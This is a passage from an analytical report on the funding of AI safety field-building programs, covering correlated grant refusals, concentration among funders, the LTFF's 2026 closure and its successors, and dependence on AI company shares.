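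Another participant disagreed and said they knew of several funders who were very happy to disagree with Open Philanthropy and had considered supporting the center but decided against it. As they understood it, these funders had their own reasons and were not just reacting to Open Philanthropy's decision. This comment is more informative than the first because the participant claimed to know some of the people involved. But neither participant named the funders or gave their reasons, so an outsider can't settle the question.

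The center's finances would have looked much the same whether each funder assessed it carefully and found the same fault or they all copied one early refusal. In the first case, the funders were right to refuse, and having more of them was never meant to protect a program from that. In the second, they all relied on a single assessment, which could have been wrong.

Apart thought people in AI safety read too much into refusals and too readily accepted a project's closure if Open Philanthropy would not fund it. It cited investors who passed on Amazon and Airbnb early on, and the rejected grant applications of Katalin Karikó, a biochemist whose work later helped make mRNA vaccines possible. These examples show that evaluators can miss something important, but they leave out the many rejected projects that would have failed. Apart accepted that a refusal from Open Philanthropy was sometimes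 a better signal than one from the National Science Foundation.

### Grant data that would measure the correlation

Published grant lists can't show how often funders fail at the same time, because they seldom include refusals. A useful dataset would record every renewal application each program made, the amount it asked for, the date and result of each decision, and whether the money was restricted. It would also need to separate programs a funder refused from programs that never applied. Otherwise AI Safety Camp, which hardly ever approached Open Philanthropy, would look as if Open Philanthropy had turned it down every year.

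With such data, the calculation is simple. Let a and b be the shares of programs that two funders refuse, and let c be the share that both refuse. The correlation between their refusals is

r = (c − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Suppose two funders each refuse 20 of the same 100 programs. If they decide independently, they would both refuse about 4. In the model with a common shock, they would both refuse about 11, averaged over many years, a correlation of 0.44 between their refusals.

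A high correlation between funders' refusals could mean that they ran short of money at the same time, or that they were all good at spotting weak programs. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need the evaluators' scores so they could compare programs of similar quality. They could also track refusals over time, since those caused by a shortage should fall at several funders once money returns.

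Researchers could test whether funders defer to one another by comparing programs with similar scores and checking whether a second funder was more likely to refuse a program after learning that the first had refused it. They could also examine how donors responded to the SFF's list of further opportunities. The SFF asked anyone who made a significant contribution after reading the list to get in touch, so it may already know how many donors followed its advice.

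Even complete records would leave researchers unsure how often rare shocks occur. A shock that happened in 10% of years would have a 35% chance of not occurring in a given decade, and FTX's collapse is the only one of its scale in this account. Researchers could learn much more about shared evaluators and deference, which affect decisions in every round. The LTFF and the SFF could start by comparing their past scores and refusals confidentially and publishing only the totals.

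## Whether the growth in funding since 2024 has removed the risk

Far more money is now available for AI safety than when the LTFF ran short in 2023. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. The LTFF's six-month gap in 2023 was $3.84 million, about 1% of that amount.

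### The case that 2023 is past

Funders also decide faster. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. It promises a decision within three months on applications to its open call for training programs, events and groups, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). In 2023, AI Safety Camp's organisers thought the camp fitted none of this funder's programs. A camp with twelve months of funding could now apply to four funders in sequence if each took three months to decide.

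The strongest evidence for this view concerns people who have just finished a program. In the summer of 2023, MATS graduates had to wait for the LTFF. In May 2026, BlueDot Impact, which began as a provider of AI safety courses, launched Career Transition Grants of up to $200,000 for people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Applicants wait 12 days on average. By 1 November BlueDot had made 95 of these grants, worth $5.65 million, slightly more than the LTFF paid out for all purposes in the eleven months from May 2023.

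### How concentrated the money is

Manifund's bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, estimates what each main funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($M) | Expected 2026 ($M) | Applications on 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Specific calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | None |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | None |
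| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | None |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | None |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Open |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Open |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | None |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | None |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Open |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 | Open |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Open |
| LTFF (2025), Transformative AI Fund (2026) | 1.2 | 4 | Open |
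| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. For 2025, the effective number of funders, worked out from the amounts instead of the shares, is

N = 566.2² / (409² + 60² + 35² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 6² + 1.2²) = 1.85

and the same calculation for 2026 gives 3.0. The field as a whole should therefore depend less on one funder in 2026 than it did in 2025.

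However, much of this improvement depends on two forecasts. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety. By November it had not published a list of the grants, and the $250 million in the table is an estimate. Without the foundation, N for 2026 is 2.4. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, gave its target of $200 million in a job advertisement that it has since taken down. If the foundation gave nothing and Longview only repeated its $60 million from 2025, N would be 2.1, the same as the 2023 figure for Open Philanthropy, the SFF and the LTFF.

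The figures for Coefficient Giving are also uncertain. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more widely. Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million covers a narrower range of work and would give a share of 69% and an N of 2.0. But the public lists omit some very large grants, such as $160 million in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The amount Coefficient Giving commits in a year can also differ a lot from what grantees can spend that year, because some commitments cover several years. For example, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, will receive $68 million over three years.

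The table counts some money twice, because Coefficient Giving helps fund BlueDot and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. It also separates some of Dustin Moskovitz's giving from Coefficient Giving's. He joined Jaan Tallinn as a funder of the SFF's main 2026 round and supplied $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. He also offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Counting both sums with Coefficient Giving's raises its share to 56% and lowers N to 2.9. However, the table overstates concentration by treating Longview and Astralis as single funders, since each handles money from many donors. Astralis has well over a dozen, and none dominates.

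Concentration has therefore changed less than the totals suggest. Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of what the three main funders gave in 2023, close to Coefficient Giving's expected share in 2026, though the two estimates use different lists and definitions. The amount other funders give has grown much more. If Coefficient Giving had stopped all its grants in 2026, the others in the table would still have expected to give $852 million, over ten times what all three funders gave in 2023. But small programs would struggle to get some of that money, because they would be competing with every large organisation that had just lost its main grant.

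### How much of the money small programs can apply for

Only six of the thirteen funders accept general applications. They expect to give $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Another six, with $710 million between them, had no open application route on 1 November and mostly look for grantees themselves. These six may never consider a camp whose organisers don't know anyone who works there.

The amount open to general applications has more than tripled, from about $42 million in 2025 to $142 million, while its share of total funding has stayed at about 7%. But 77% of the $142 million comes from the SFF and Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn and Moskovitz are major donors to both.

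Larger grants don't help small programs much. The average grant on Coefficient Giving's main public list for AI was $1.7 million in 2025 and $3.2 million in 2026, although the 2026 list is incomplete. In 2026, Coefficient Giving made more grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks than in all previous years combined. It expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on what it considers most important.

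Coefficient Giving also says staff time is the main limit on its work. Manifund counts 43 grantmaking staff on Coefficient Giving's AI teams. If they commit $1 billion in a year and each works 1,800 hours, they commit about $13,000 per hour. At that rate, AI Safety Camp's $58,000 bare-bones edition would justify four and a half hours of staff time, including reading the application, talking to the organisers and writing up the decision. A grantmaker who spent two days on it would have to believe it was unusually good for its size. This estimate is rough because not all 43 people investigate grants, but it explains why a funder with plenty of money might neglect small programs.

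One solution is to give a large sum to an organisation that specialises in small grants. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its funding for career changes to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. This resembles the arrangement that Open Philanthropy ended in 2023, when it stopped giving the LTFF a fixed grant. The handover should get money to newcomers faster, but BlueDot's applicants will still depend on Coefficient Giving, which in 2025 also gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years. BlueDot says it has raised $71 million in total, so it has other supporters.

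A 2026 funding round suggests that small projects could still use more money. The donor Anton Makiievskyi gave $1 million to start grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund. It received 581 applications, and its reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33, at an average of about $30,000. If all 33 were among those endorsed, 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Funding them at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, half a percent of what Coefficient Giving committed in August. Some of them may have found money elsewhere, and reviewers may have endorsed some that weren't good.

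### The closure of the LTFF

The LTFF closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left, enough for about three more years at its 2025 rate of 20 grants totaling $1.2 million. In 2023 it had more good applications than it could fund, but by 2026 its managers wanted to do other things.

On 11 August, EA Funds announced the closure of the LTFF and launched the Transformative AI Fund, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, though he cautioned that other managers might disagree with some of them. One was that several other funders now make many grants for technical research, career changes and field-building, whereas few made grants in AI safety when the LTFF began in 2017. Another was that he and his colleagues had other work that they thought did more good. Oliver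 Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons.

Parikh also found it hard to make some of the grants he was keenest on. Grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy took a lot of time and created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's parent charity. He noticed he was limiting which grants he considered to suit the charity's operations. He thought this was a reasonable compromise for the charity, but he didn't want to make it himself.

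His other reason was that he doubted a shortage of evaluators' time was the biggest obstacle to spending billions effectively. He thought the field more urgently needed people who notice what others have overlooked and act on it. He believed full-time grantmakers seldom develop that kind of insight because they spend too little time doing research or building organisations. The LTFF had therefore relied on part-time grantmakers.

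EA Funds has taken the opposite approach with the new fund, hiring Lowe Lundin to run it full-time, partly because its Animal Welfare Fund had done so well after hiring a full-time head. Parikh may be right about grants that need an original view of where AI is going. But an organiser who wants $40,000 to run a course a second time mostly needs someone to read the application and answer on time, which the LTFF's part-time managers often struggled to do in 2023.

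The managers closed the LTFF rather than pass on its name because donors had trusted their judgment in particular. They set aside about $2.8 million of its money for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and kept the final say over those grants. The remaining sum, about $0.9 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund. Applicants who had agreed to share their applications did not need to reapply to Lightcone Commons, and the managers promised to answer everyone still waiting.

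Lightcone Commons waived its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader replied that the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, the people choosing the grants would often be friends or former colleagues of the recipients.

### The funds that replaced it

The Transformative AI Fund fills the LTFF's old role most directly. Anyone can apply at any time, and its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. But it started with only about $1 million from the LTFF and is still raising money. Manifund expects it to give $4 million in 2026. By 1 November it had published no grants, though its first quarterly report was not due until the end of the year. On its application form, the fund warned of longer waits than the usual six to eight weeks.

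The fund may also be less interested in entry programs than the LTFF was. In the launch announcement, EA Funds argued that the field already had plenty of fellowships and courses for developing people but did much less to help new organisations start. Field-building is still within the fund's scope, and a new camp would count as a new organisation. But an established camp running the same program again may not be new enough for this fund or large enough for Coefficient Giving.

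Lightcone Commons has much more money. Habryka launched it in July 2026 with the post *Lightcone Commons*. Individuals, companies and charities can all get grants from it. The funders on its tentative first-round list offered about $24 million in total. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them, the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund about $2 million each, and two individuals smaller sums. The effective number of funders is therefore about 4.

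When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a funder with $10 million and another with $5 million would each pay up to $90,000 for a camp. The first pays $60,000 and the second $30,000. If the smaller funder leaves before the round ends, the larger one covers the full $90,000, but its budget then runs out sooner, so projects lower on its list lose their grants. Once the round is final, funders have two months to send the money, and Habryka will bar any that miss the deadline from future rounds.

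Results from the first round were due around 23 October, but Lightcone Commons had published none by 1 November. It said on its website that it expected to give about $45 million in total, far more than the $15 million to $25 million Habryka had forecast. Some applicants had apparently already heard, since the forecasting company Manifold Markets said the funders had decided to give it $275,000. Until the full list is published, outsiders cannot tell how much went to entry programs or who supplied the extra money.

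A program that can't wait for a round can ask one of the platform's "direct grantors", people with a budget to make grants immediately. If the program later wins money in a round, the first part of that money repays the grantor. Such a grant could have helped AI Safety Support in 2023. Habryka also hopes to hold monthly rounds from early 2027, with decisions in two to three weeks on average.

Very small grants are now much easier to get. Besides its career grants, BlueDot had made 1,181 "rapid grants" by November. These averaged about $3,000 and were usually made within five days. They now cover events and community projects as well as individuals' work, so they could pay for a local reading group or a weekend hackathon. BlueDot also offers $20,000 to $200,000 to start a new project and decides in about four weeks. Manifund funded around 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, at an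 average of about $42,000 each.

These funds share some evaluators. Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, and Parikh, who advises it, also evaluate grants for Lightcone Commons, as does Habryka. An applicant who failed to convince them at one fund might meet them again at another. But Lightcone Commons has fifteen evaluators, and a funder can follow any of them, so one sceptic can't block a grant. BlueDot and the GTR AI Safety Fund, a German fund that aims to respond within 21 days, offer applicants a more independent opinion.

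### Programs in difficulty in 2026

Some routes into the field still narrowed in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, paused its PhD fellowship and took no applications that autumn while it reassessed the program. Manifund does not cite a lack of money as the reason. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund announced no new grantees in 2026 and appeared to be winding down.

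Applicants to the SFF could convince its evaluators in a year of plentiful money and still not get funded. The main 2026 round recommended $63.1 million, more than double the top of its estimated range, but the head of the company that runs the SFF admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays. Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund did not go through. The SFF also withdrew one recommendation three days after announcing the round because it objected to the recipient's public statements.

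It is harder to find out how many entry programs closed or cut back. Manifund's bulletin covers funders, so a camp that stopped running would not appear in it. At least one established program, AI Safety Camp, was still appealing for money in January 2026.

### Dependence on AI company shares

Many people expect giving to grow much further as AI companies go public. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports an estimate that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion.

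Three sources of charitable money depend directly on Anthropic's share price. The company gave 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, its employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, and it matches those pledges with up to three shares for each one. Together these were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Since all three are in shares, their value is roughly

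V = 1.64p

where p is the share price in dollars and V is in billions. When the price fell to $87.64 within days of the listing, V fell to about $144 billion. A change of one dollar in the price moves it by $1.64 billion, nearly as much as all the AI safety giving expected in 2026.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price in October. At the listing price less than a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion. It isn't legally binding, and the founders can withdraw it.

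Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, let alone to entry programs. The Public Benefit Fund has not announced when it will start giving money away, and Anthropic's recent local donations went to Bay Area charities such as a food bank. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, as KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports. Some may then put their shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

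But even a small fraction would change the field. If AI safety received 1% of the $144 billion each year on top of the giving expected in 2026, the total would be about $3.3 billion. If Anthropic's share price then halved, and the OpenAI Foundation halved its $250 million because its stake had also lost value, the field would lose about a quarter of its income in one year. A program supported by an Anthropic engineer, the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation would have three funders, but one fall in AI shares could make all of them give less. Adding more donors from AI companies would do little to protect it.

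Existing funders may also be exposed to a fall in AI shares. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and a spokesperson says he and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025. They have not said which one, so outsiders can't tell how much of Coefficient Giving's future budget depends on the stake. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding now partly because it expects other donors to bring more money later. A fall in AI shares could weaken that reason even if Coefficient Giving's own money were safe.

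An interviewee in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* argued that gifts of legitimately earned shares would not face clawbacks even if the whole industry collapsed. A program could therefore safely spend a donation it had already received, whereas AI Safety Camp had to hold back some of its FTX money. Promised gifts would still shrink or disappear in a collapse, as they did for many of the FTX Future Fund's grantees.

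Some new funders reduce this risk. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and the German technology investor Jan Beckers has promised the GTR fund €50 million over three to seven years. A technology investor's wealth may fall along with AI shares, but less directly than an Anthropic employee's. Of the two funders, only the GTR fund accepts applications from anyone.

The new money could also cause trouble if it arrives late. Coefficient Giving is encouraging its strongest grantees to hire more people and raise salaries so that they are ready to use the money. Apart Research's crisis in 2025 followed a similar bet on rising funding. If many organisations expand in 2026 and the donations don't follow, they will need large grants to keep their staff, and small camps and courses will compete with them for the same money.
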